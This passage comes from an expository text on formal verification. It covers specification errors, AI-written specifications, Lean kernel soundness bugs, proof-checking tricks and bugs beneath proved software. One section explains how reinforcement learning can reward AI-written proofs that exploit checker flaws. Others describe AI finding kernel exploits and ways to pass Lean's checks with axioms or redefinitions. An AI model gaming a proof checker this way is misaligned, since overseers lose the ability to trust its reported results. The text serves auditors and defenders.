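A force in the direction of motion adds energy, as when somebody pushes a child on a swing. The bridge loses energy through damping, mostly friction in its joints and materials. The crowd adds more energy as it grows, so there is a critical number of people, N, above which the sway builds up instead of dying away:

N = 8π c f M / k

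Here c is the damping ratio, f is the number of sways per second and M is the mass that takes part in the motion. In a test on one span, the deck hardly moved until about 160 people were walking on it, and then a few more made the sway grow quickly.

Engineers could have proved that the design met the standard's strength and vibration rules. One can describe the failure as a false assumption about how crowds walk or as a missing property about sideways movement. A literature search would have helped, because Yozo Fujino and colleagues had described the same effect on a crowded Japanese footbridge in 1993. A finite-element simulation would not have helped, because it applies only the forces that engineers enter. Arup fixed the bridge by adding about 90 dampers, which worked because the number of people the bridge can carry without swaying is proportional to its damping.

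### Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors that Paul Kocher and colleagues describe in "Spectre Attacks" (2018). The attack exploits two features that make processors fast. A processor keeps recently used data in a small cache, from which it can load a value in a few nanoseconds instead of about a hundred. It also predicts what a program will do next and executes those instructions early, discarding the results if the prediction was wrong.

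Suppose a program contains these lines:

```
if (x < length)
    y = table[512 * data[x]];
```

The attacker supplies many valid values of `x`, so that the processor predicts the test will succeed. Then the attacker supplies an `x` so far beyond the end of `data` that `data[x]` is a secret byte elsewhere in memory. While the processor waits for `length`, it runs ahead, reads the secret byte, say 83, and loads entry 512 × 83 of the table. When the test fails, the processor discards `y`, but the table entry remains in the cache. The attacker times a load from each of the 256 possible positions and finds that the one for 83 is fast.

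An instruction-set specification defines what the registers and memory contain after each instruction. The processor met that specification, so a proof against it would have passed. The missing property concerns timing. If two runs of a program differ only in the secret data, an attacker should measure the same times for both. This property is unusually hard to express because no single run violates it. "Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation" (2021), by Marco Guarnieri and colleagues, proposes a way to add such guarantees to instruction-set specifications, which gives chip designers a precise property to prove.

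### Are AI-written specifications worse?

On small problems, AI now writes specifications at least as well as the people who build benchmarks. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave three AI agents the 161 problems of CLEVER, a Lean benchmark in which each problem has an English description of a function and a reference specification written by a person. The agents wrote their own specifications from the descriptions, then tried to prove them equivalent to the references. The table shows the results when the agents had detailed instructions.

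| Agent | Valid reading of the description | Proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 34.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.4% | 26.1% |

Most of the gap comes from the references. The audit found that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's builders reviewed and accepted every finding. In 15, a person had written "and" where "if … then" was needed, the same mistake as in "near and down". In others, the writer had misplaced brackets or misread the description. The AI specifications rarely had notation errors. Their faults were mostly missing conditions, which a reviewer may find harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

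The "valid" column warrants some caution because the agents judged validity themselves, and Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected only Claude's work. The functions are also tiny compared with a railway controller.

In thirteen more problems, the reference was sound but the description allowed another reading. Most of these disagreements were about inputs at the edge of what the function should accept. Claude then tried to list every reasonable reading of the 105 problems it had not matched. It wrote 290 specifications, but only 15 were equivalent to the reference. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) treats this as normal because one sentence can have several legitimate formal versions. For example, "The barrier opens after the train has passed" does not settle what should happen when a second train is already near, so an AI that silently picks one reading is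 making a design decision. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) distinguishes this ambiguity from mistranslation, in which a model drops part of a sentence, adds too much or covers only the common cases.

### Properties that check nothing

CLEVER supplies a description of what each function should do. Without one, AI also has to decide which properties matter, and the results have been weaker. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026), Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods to companies, looked at specifications that beginners had produced with AI. In two of them, the AI chose properties that follow directly from the definitions. One specification lets a program import a data file if the file is signed or if a policy allows unsigned files. The AI then asked the tool to check that the program cannot import an unsigned file when the policy forbids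 it. In the other, a single step records that the program has detected an attack and sets its decision to "block". The AI's property was that whenever the program has detected an attack, the decision is "block".

Wayne calls these "obvious" properties. They can catch a typing error, but the value of formal methods lies in subtle properties, which fail because two things happen in an unlucky order or because an early mistake causes harm many steps later. Claude could not produce a good property of this kind, or one requiring that something eventually happens, even when Wayne and a client explicitly asked for it. An expert in distributed systems got a complex property from an AI, so the user may account for part of the difference. Wayne expected that the article could soon be out of date, and models have improved a great deal since. But it is still worth checking whether an AI has written only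 obvious properties, because a long list of passed properties looks reassuring even when they test nothing.

### Nine aerospace systems

In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, translates engineering requirements. They ran their system, SpecVerify, on 58 requirements from a challenge set published by Lockheed Martin, which covers nine systems, including an airspeed monitor and an autopilot's safety logic. Claude turned each requirement into a half-formal description and then into assertions in the C program, which ESBMC, a model checker for C, tried to prove or refute. An earlier NASA-led team had formalised the same requirements by hand, so Wang and colleagues could compare the two versions.

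Claude's version was logically equivalent to the earlier team's for 46 requirements, or 79.3%. Four others had no earlier version to compare because the temporal logic available to that team could not express them. Where both versions existed, they agreed about 85% of the time. The disagreements included two misunderstandings, two missing assumptions and a pair of assertions that Claude swapped between two requirements.

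One missing assumption was that the aircraft weighs more than zero. The requirements document did not mention it, and Claude followed the document, but the people had added it anyway. The omission is harmless here because it only makes the property harder to prove. Following the document this closely could matter more if it omits something every engineer in the company knows. The document itself caused one of the misunderstandings. It described an error as any difference among three signals, but the actual system takes a majority vote.

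SpecVerify reached a correct verdict on 27 of the 58 requirements, or 46.5%, the same as NASA's tool. Most of the remaining cases ran out of time, so this figure is weak evidence about translation. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the model checker, also points out that nine systems from one industrial context are a small sample.

SpecVerify found an error that NASA's older tool had missed. A program chose the middle one of three signals by picking whichever was closest to their average. This method works with exact fractions, which NASA's tool used, but real processors round numbers. When one signal is about 10²⁴ and the others are close to zero, rounding makes the two small ones look equally far from the average, and the program can pick the wrong one. No healthy sensor would report such a number, but monitors like this one exist to handle sensors that have failed.

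### Specifications taken from a program

An AI can also derive a specification from existing code. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) tests this on a restaurant's payment software. Dubray owns the restaurant, and Claude models had written the software. Seven models received about 3,000 lines of source and wrote specifications of how each event changes the payment state. Dubray scored these specifications against 101 recorded steps of the real program.

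The simplest format was a plain function that takes the current state and an event and returns the next state. In that format, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got every step right, and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 got 95.8% right. Haiku scored zero in a format that required a particular software library, because it copied the way the restaurant's code connected to the library instead of following the instructions. Its specifications never ran, although most of their logic was correct. The format mattered more than whether the language was JavaScript or a formal one.

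As with the chip assertions that AI wrote from existing designs, a perfect score here means only that the specification matches the program, including its faults. In some of the recorded runs, the software accepted a card payment of $16.80 for an order of $21.80 and marked the order as paid. A specification had to reproduce that behaviour to get full marks, so a proof that the program meets the specification would treat the $5 underpayment as correct. Specifications written from code are still useful for finding out what a program does.

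### Can an algorithm guarantee a faithful translation?

In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argued that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, however capable AI becomes. Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The textbook picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

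p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, and the remark is about a number that does not exist. A faithful translator would then have to refuse the sentence. To be right every time, it would need to determine for every polynomial whether such an n exists. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide in general whether such equations have solutions. Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more unknowns the translator's problem is harder still, and would remain unsolvable even for a machine that could tell whether any given program eventually stops. They produce versions of any desired difficulty by adding further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the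 definition.

Letting the AI try translations until Lean accepts one does not avoid the problem. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n always has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the textbook's number does not exist. But Lean's standard function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If the translation uses that function, n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the theorem.

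Lean defines division by zero as zero, and default values like this can cause trouble in engineering. Suppose a specification calculates water flow as volume divided by time and requires it to stay below a limit. If a clock fault makes the measured time zero, the calculated flow is also zero, which satisfies the limit even if the actual flow exceeds it.

The impossibility theorem should worry engineers less. It rules out a single algorithm that handles every text, just as no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. Model checkers can still answer that question for many useful programs. Engineers can also restrict what people may write. If every quantity has a declared unit and a finite range, and nobody may refer to "the smallest" of something without showing that it exists, the textbook's puzzle cannot arise and a computer could in principle check every combination. *Natural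 Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) argues that a formal translation is only meaningful relative to a fixed vocabulary, the intended meaning of each term and a background theory. An engineering project can fix all three in advance, which mathematicians writing for one another rarely do.

No such restriction would prevent another error that Bastounis and colleagues describe, in which the AI writes a well-formed sentence with the wrong meaning. Asked to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers", it might write "there are infinitely many prime numbers" instead. Both statements are precise and true, and Lean would accept a proof of either. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, from Microsoft Research, similarly argues that a computer can check a program against a specification, but no algorithm can ensure that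 the specification is correct. An algorithm can't check the specification against intentions that people haven't written down.

Bastounis and colleagues also describe a failure caused by ordinary mistakes rather than exotic polynomials. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. A Lean user examined one book in which AI had supposedly formalised 56% of the target statements, and found no accurate formalisations. Meta had mainly used other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

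### Structured requirement languages

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, restricts the language in practice. An engineer writes requirements in a fixed pattern that names a condition, a component, a time limit and a response. For the crossing, one might write:

```
whenever train_near the barrier shall within 10 seconds satisfy down
```

FRET converts the sentence into temporal logic by fixed rules, with no AI involved, so the same sentence always gives the same formula. It also distinguishes words that people mix up, such as "whenever", which refers to every moment the condition holds, and "when", which refers to the moment it becomes true. FRET can show what the sentence means on example timelines. It can also check whether any system could satisfy a set of requirements together, which would catch "near and down".

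The remaining weak points are the steps people still do by hand, which are rewriting the original requirement in FRET's pattern and connecting names such as `train_near` to variables in the program. Wang and colleagues found such a mistake in the earlier manual study. Somebody had connected part of one property to a constant zero instead of a counter's "+1" step, so the check could overlook inputs above 50.0. FRET also has trouble with requirements that count events or depend on complicated histories. A sensible process would have AI propose the structured sentence, an engineer approve it, and FRET's rules convert it.

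A structured sentence can still rest on a false assumption. The requirement "Whenever both legs are compressed, the aircraft shall allow the reversers to deploy" is clear, but it would not have helped in the Warsaw accident.

### Checks for trivially true properties

For a property of the form "whenever A, then B", a tool can replace B with "false" and run the proof again. If the new property also passes, A never happens, so the original property checked nothing. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in "Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas" (1997) that about 20% of properties typically passed this way in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that every such pass pointed to a real problem. The check takes little extra work, so there is hardly any reason to skip it.

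The opposite mistake is a specification that no program can meet. CLEVER's scoring could not detect this. It counts two impossible specifications as equivalent because every program fails both. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases among Claude's successful proofs. They suggest requiring a working program for each specification to show that it can be met.

Neither check would catch that the import rule in Wayne's example just repeats the definition. Unsigned files do occur, so the property isn't vacuous, and working programs satisfy it. A reviewer could instead ask whether any sequence of steps could put an unsigned file in the program's database, which can't be determined from the definition alone.

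### Deliberately broken designs

A team can also write designs that are obviously bad and check whether the specification rejects them. For the crossing, these might include a barrier that never rises, one that falls without warning, and one that opens between two trains ten seconds apart. If the specification accepts any of them, it is missing a property. The Edinburgh researchers used the same method to measure AI-written chip assertions, but their faults came from edits to an existing design. Here, people choose the faults from what they know about crossings and past accidents.

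The method depends on somebody thinking of the fault, but that may be less of a limit than it sounds. Kocher published a timing attack on encryption in 1996, 22 years before Spectre, so a chip designer could have tried the method with a processor that leaks data through timing.

Deliberately breaking the braking logic would not have exposed the mistake at Warsaw, because the logic worked as intended. The team would have needed to test what happened when its assumptions about the environment failed. Dubray's audit of the payment software did this systematically. The model of the software and its surroundings had five switches, each allowing one more thing to go wrong, such as a failed database write. Every checked property held with all five switches off, but with any one of them on, the model checker found a violation within nine steps.

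The audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures, and Dubray reproduced three of them by running the unmodified program against a simulated payment service. In the most serious case, a member of staff cancels a sale while the request to create the payment is still on its way. The terminal finds nothing to cancel, the payment is then created, and the customer taps a card and is charged for a sale that the till shows as cancelled. The software has no record from which to recover. For the A320, a switch that let one landing-gear leg touch down before the other would have produced the Warsaw sequence almost immediately.

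### Independent second specifications

If two people or two AI models write specifications separately, a tool can look for cases where the specifications disagree. The CLEVER audit gives good evidence that this helps. When agents only tried to prove programs correct against the reference specifications, they exposed about half of the flawed ones. For many of the others, they wrote a program and proved that it satisfied the flawed specification. Comparing the reference with a second specification exposed most of the rest. The list of 81 flawed problems (80 references and one helper definition) comes from Claude's verdicts, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them also judged the reference to be at fault in 77 of these.

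Two authors can still make the same mistake. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million tests each, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. AI models trained on much the same text could share even more mistakes.

The audit had used an emulator of the payment company's service, produced by the same author and AI models as the software. Dubray found a mistake that the two shared by sending the same payment request twice to the company's own test service. The error reply put the payment's identifier in a different field from the one the software and emulator used, so a section of recovery code could never run. Tests against the emulator could not have revealed this. A second specification is most useful when its author works from different evidence, such as the real service or the supplier's documents.

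### Running the specification

Many specifications can run as programs. Engineers can step through a simulated day at the crossing and ask signallers whether each response is what they want. They can also replay recordings of a real system and look for steps that the specification forbids. To test whether the recordings could reveal a faulty specification, Dubray removed a rule from a correct one. The three recorded steps that depended on that rule failed and all the others passed, so the recordings could detect that omission.

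Replay works only for situations that someone has recorded. A recording of an A320 landing on one leg would have shown the conflict, but recordings of level landings would not. Before the Millennium Bridge opened, nobody could have recorded a crowd on it, but a few hundred people could have walked across it as a test.

Some requirements become clear only when the right person sees a concrete proposal. An early version of the repair for the payment software issued automatic refunds when a card was charged too little. The model checker confirmed that the repair would not refund anyone twice, provided the payment company handled repeated requests as expected. Then Dubray, as the restaurant's owner, pointed out that the till does not check which employees may give refunds, so the repair would have let everyone who used the till give them.

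## Can a machine-checked proof be wrong?

Even a perfect specification gives no protection if the proof checker accepts an invalid proof. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of a famous mathematical conjecture. More often, the proof is valid but establishes less than its readers assume. An AI trained to get proofs accepted may learn to exploit both weaknesses.

### What the kernel checks

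Lean stores a proof as an expression whose type is the statement it proves. Suppose `stop` proves "if the reading is at least 290, the command is off", and `high` proves "the reading is at least 290". The expression `stop high` applies `stop` to `high`. The kernel checks that `high` proves the condition `stop` needs, then gives the expression the type "the command is off". If `high` proved only that the reading is at least 280, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the expression. A long proof contains millions of such steps, and at the end the kernel compares the resulting type with the theorem.

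Designers keep the kernel small because a mistake in it, unlike a mistake by the AI that wrote the proof, can cause the checker to accept a false theorem. Such a mistake in the kernel is called a soundness bug. One false statement is enough to prove any other. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by 3 gives 0 = 3, and adding 299 to both sides gives 299 = 302. The checker could then accept a proof that a tank's water stays below 300 cm when it actually peaks at 302 cm.

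Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he prefers an older design by Robin Milner, in which the programming language ensures that only a few trusted functions can create theorems. That design doesn't need to store proofs. Lean stores them partly so that a second program can check them, which he compares to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown.

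### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no unfinished steps and no added axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

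Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) says the developers had a fix within an hour of the report. They released a corrected version the same day.

The bug was in the part of the kernel that processes new data types. A definition can place one data type inside another and pass the inner type a parameter that none of the stored data uses. The kernel built a simplified helper definition that left out the unused parameter, so it never checked what the parameter contained. Lean's ordinary front end does check it, so exploiting the bug required a small program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Lean permits this because many projects generate definitions automatically.

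Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug of its own. Bailey's project had fixed that bug about a week earlier, and the disproof passed only the older version. The disproof exploited both faults by putting an expression in the parameter that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda bug report.

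In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) warned that anyone using Lean proofs as certification evidence, such as for aircraft software or security products, should recheck them with the corrected kernel. A malicious imported library could also have carried the exploit. But no accepted theorem appears to have been invalidated. The only invalid result De Moura names is the Collatz disproof, and an honest proof was very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. Rechecking takes only computer time, because the proofs do not change.

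People found more bugs that summer, many of them with AI. A week before the Collatz report, Lean (2026) had fixed a different soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then searched the kernel with AI models and found several others. The September release notes from Lean (2026) describe three more ways to prove a contradiction, all of which needed deliberately constructed input. De Moura expects this to continue because, as Brossard quotes him, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

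### Valid proofs that establish too little

A Lean user sees two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof relies on another theorem left unfinished with `sorry`. Lean's guide to validating proofs therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, so it appears in the list if any step is unfinished, whether in the proof itself or in a theorem it relies on.

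The list of axioms should contain at most Lean's three standard ones. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal. Any other entry needs an explanation. For example, an engineer might have added the tank sensor's maximum error of 5 cm as an axiom. This is legitimate, but it is clearer to make it a condition in the theorem, where every reader will see it.

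An added axiom can also conceal a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When the requested part was at a very distant position, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Lean has an option to run a compiled program and accept its answer as an axiom. The security company's researchers used this option to combine the two answers and "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue ticks. The kernel was not at fault, and the added axiom was visible as a fourth entry in the list of axioms.

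Definitions are harder to audit because a familiar name or symbol can have an unfamiliar meaning. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, redefined the plus sign as multiplication and then proved "1 + 0 = 0", which is true under that definition because one times zero is zero. Lean's standard checks at the time all passed, and they displayed the theorem with the plus sign.

A formal proof may also differ from the written argument accompanying it. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. If a supplier provides a readable safety argument with a Lean proof, the Lean proof may support the conclusion without confirming the argument that the engineers read.

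### Why an AI may exploit the gaps

Developers often train theorem-proving models with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. A trick that gets past the checker earns the same reward as a genuine proof, so training can reinforce it even if the model has no intention to deceive.

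When a theorem is true and fairly easy to prove, most of the proofs a checker accepts will be genuine. But a faulty controller makes its safety theorem false, so any accepted proof must exploit a flaw in the checking process, and a long enough search could find such a proof. Lean's guide therefore puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as proofs by someone trying to mislead.

Some tricks don't require a bug. The documentation for Comparator, a proof-checking tool for Lean, describes a challenge in which a solver must settle a conjecture by filling in a blank with "true" or "false" and proving the answer correct. The solver could instead fill in the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself.

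### Buzzard's questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, responded on the Xena blog with *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which gives a set of questions to ask before trusting such code.

Buzzard begins by asking whether the Lean statement matches the claim in words. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless version in Lean might be:

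```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This statement is false, although it looks right. Lean's natural numbers, written `ℕ`, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still compile the statement as a definition, but nobody could prove it without an exploit.

An expert can spot that mistake in one line, but other statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument is reasonable for a classification, where a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and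 make the theorem false. The argument is poor for a safety specification, because leaving out a requirement makes the proof easier.

The Lean code may also be about a theorem other than the paper's main one. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one, the paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem.

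Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles. Anthropic had asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Compiling a Lean project can run programs that delete files, so Buzzard put the proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that no judgement was possible until the code compiled. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. A water company might face the same problem with a large proof about its controller, and if only the supplier has a computer big enough to check the proof, the water company still has to rely on the supplier's word.

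### A separate statement and several kernels

Comparator protects against most of these tricks by keeping the theorem away from whoever writes the proof. The buyer writes the statement, without a proof, in a trusted file. The tool compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data. It then checks four things:

- The submitted theorem is the same as the buyer's.
- Every definition that the statement uses is the same, which would expose a redefined plus sign.
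- The proof uses only the axioms that the buyer permits.
- The kernel accepts the proof.

The buyer must not compile the submitted file beforehand, because a malicious program in it could alter the trusted one. The tool also depends on a secure sandbox and a correct kernel. The Collatz bug got past it, according to the notes for the corrected version from Lean (2026).

Running several kernels reduces that dependence. Lean has shipped with four additional kernels since October 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. The proof shows that any collection of theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so the collection cannot contain a contradiction unless set theory does. This rules out programming mistakes of the Collatz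 kind in con-leche itself, although faults in the compiler or runtime could still affect it. The argument is slightly circular because the official kernel checked the consistency proof, but a bug in that kernel would matter here only if the proof happened to rely on it.

Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days after that criticism appeared, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further kernel mistakes that OpenAI's first search had found. Those were deliberate attacks rather than errors in published work, but they show that a second kernel can block a false proof. According to Lean's September notes, nanoda later accepted one of the false proofs that OpenAI's models had helped to find. Extra kernels therefore protect less against an AI that searches for faults than against random errors,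 because the AI can look for a proof that passes every kernel.

Proof size also limits external checking. Con-leche can check Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds, but in October de Moura wrote that the current method of exporting proofs to external kernels does not scale beyond ten million lines. Volunteers nevertheless ran several checkers over the 17-million-line Riemann proof a month later. De Moura wants a more compact export format and a way to recheck only the parts that have changed.

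### Kernel bugs compared with wrong specifications

For a buyer who rechecks the proof with up-to-date tools, a wrong specification is a far larger risk than a wrong proof. The known kernel bugs of 2026 needed carefully constructed input, and no genuine theorem appears to have depended on them. But about half of the human-written specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were arguably wrong, even though nobody was trying to deceive. A wrong proof could be a greater risk for a buyer who accepts a supplier's report that "Lean checked it", particularly if an AI kept trying until something passed.

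Checking a proof with more kernels does not catch a misstated theorem. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstatement used subtraction on natural numbers, which in Lean gives zero whenever the true answer would be negative. As a result, the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated theorem is true.

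An engineer could make the same mistake by accident. Suppose the tank's specification uses natural numbers and requires that the remaining space, 300 − level, is never negative. At a level of 302 cm, Lean calculates the remaining space as zero, so the requirement holds. It also holds at every other level, so an AI could prove it for any control program, including one that never turns the pump off.

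## What can fail underneath a proved program, chip or structure?

Even with the right specification and a valid proof, a theorem describes only a text, such as program code, a register-transfer description or a list of dimensions. Compilers, factories and building crews turn these texts into running programs, chips and structures, and the theorem assumes that much of their work is correct. When researchers have searched proved software for faults, nearly all those they found were in parts the proofs did not cover.

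### Testing a proved compiler

A bug in a C compiler can make a program misbehave even if its C code was proved correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years looking for such bugs with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs, and reported the results in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Each random program prints a number, so the researchers compiled it with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Csmith had to avoid all 191 kinds of mistake whose results the C standard leaves undefined, because two correct compilers could produce different numbers from a program that contained one.

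The team reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler it tested, including several that companies use for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Engineers sometimes switch off a compiler's optimisations as a precaution, but 11 of the mistranslation bugs in the popular compilers GCC and LLVM appeared even with optimisations off.

CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof, did much better but had faults too. It mistranslated this function:

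```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1. CompCert's version returned 0 because it compared the values as unsigned numbers instead of signed ones. Read as unsigned, the 32 bits that represent −1 become 4,294,967,295, which is greater than 1. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, the part that reads the C text, which the proof did not cover at the time.

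Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, which limits it to 32,768. The model left out this limit. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject numbers that were too large, and it did.

Csmith found many bugs in the other compilers' optimisers, which rearrange programs to make them faster. After about six years of processor time, it had found none in CompCert's optimiser, where the proof applied. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, although Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, which many control programs use. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover the number conversions that had gone wrong.

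### Bugs around verified distributed systems

A proved program also depends on the software around it. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

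Most of the bugs were in the shim, a thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none. In Verdi, for example, the proof assumed that the log on the disk would be intact, but a server that stopped while writing to the log could leave half an entry there. When the server restarted, the unproved code that read the log crashed on the incomplete entry.

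The other bugs were in specifications and in the tools that ran the proof checker. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT course notes, points out that a specification may guarantee too little. For instance, it may not specify whether the system is allowed to carry out a request twice, which would matter if the request were "raise the sluice gate by 10 cm".

The proofs did eliminate bugs in the most intricate part of each system, though the study is sometimes cited as evidence against verification. The remaining assumptions were few enough to test. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for the boundary between proved and unproved code, and these automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

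### The lean-zip overflow

A similar pattern appeared in 2026 in lean-zip, Claude's Lean version of zlib. Its main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment that tested the library with a Claude agent and standard fuzzing tools. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up early on code it knew to be verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. They found no memory errors in the library's own code, but found two bugs outside the proofs.

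Both bugs involve a field in a ZIP archive that gives the size of the compressed data. No theorems covered the part of lean-zip that opens archives, and it passed this number on without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive could therefore list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would run out of memory and stop.

If the archive claimed the largest possible 64-bit number, the result was worse. Lean's runtime, which is written in C++, adds 24 bytes to every such request for its own records:

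24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

A 64-bit number can't hold this sum, so it wraps round to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever lay next in memory.

The theorem about compression remained true. Checking the size field against the real file would have prevented both failures in lean-zip, and someone could have specified and proved that check. But the runtime fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so other verified programs could have triggered it in other ways.

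### What seL4's proofs assume

The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, publish a list of what they take for granted in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main items are:

| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of hand-written Arm instructions are correct |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines leave the system in a correct initial state |
| Caches and address tables | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they have no other effect on the operating-system kernel |
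| Virtual memory | The developers have identified every condition needed for the operating-system kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally |
| Other devices | No device writes directly into memory that belongs to the operating-system kernel |
| Hardware | The processor works as the model describes, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its rated conditions |
| Leaks of secrets | Secrets can leak only through the channels in the model, which leaves out timing |

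The last assumption matters only for the proof that secrets stay secret, and the developers acknowledge that it is false. Spectre exploited timing of this kind.

For a water company, the assumption about devices may need the most attention. Many network cards write incoming data to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could make the card overwrite the operating-system kernel, and the proof would then not apply. The seL4 developers therefore say that the drivers for such devices need verification too.

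The list leaves reviewers much less to check. They can read 340 lines of assembly code closely, as the seL4 team has done, but few people could review a whole conventional operating system. The developers advise anyone who doubts the proof to question these assumptions before the proof checker.

### Removing the compiler from the trusted base

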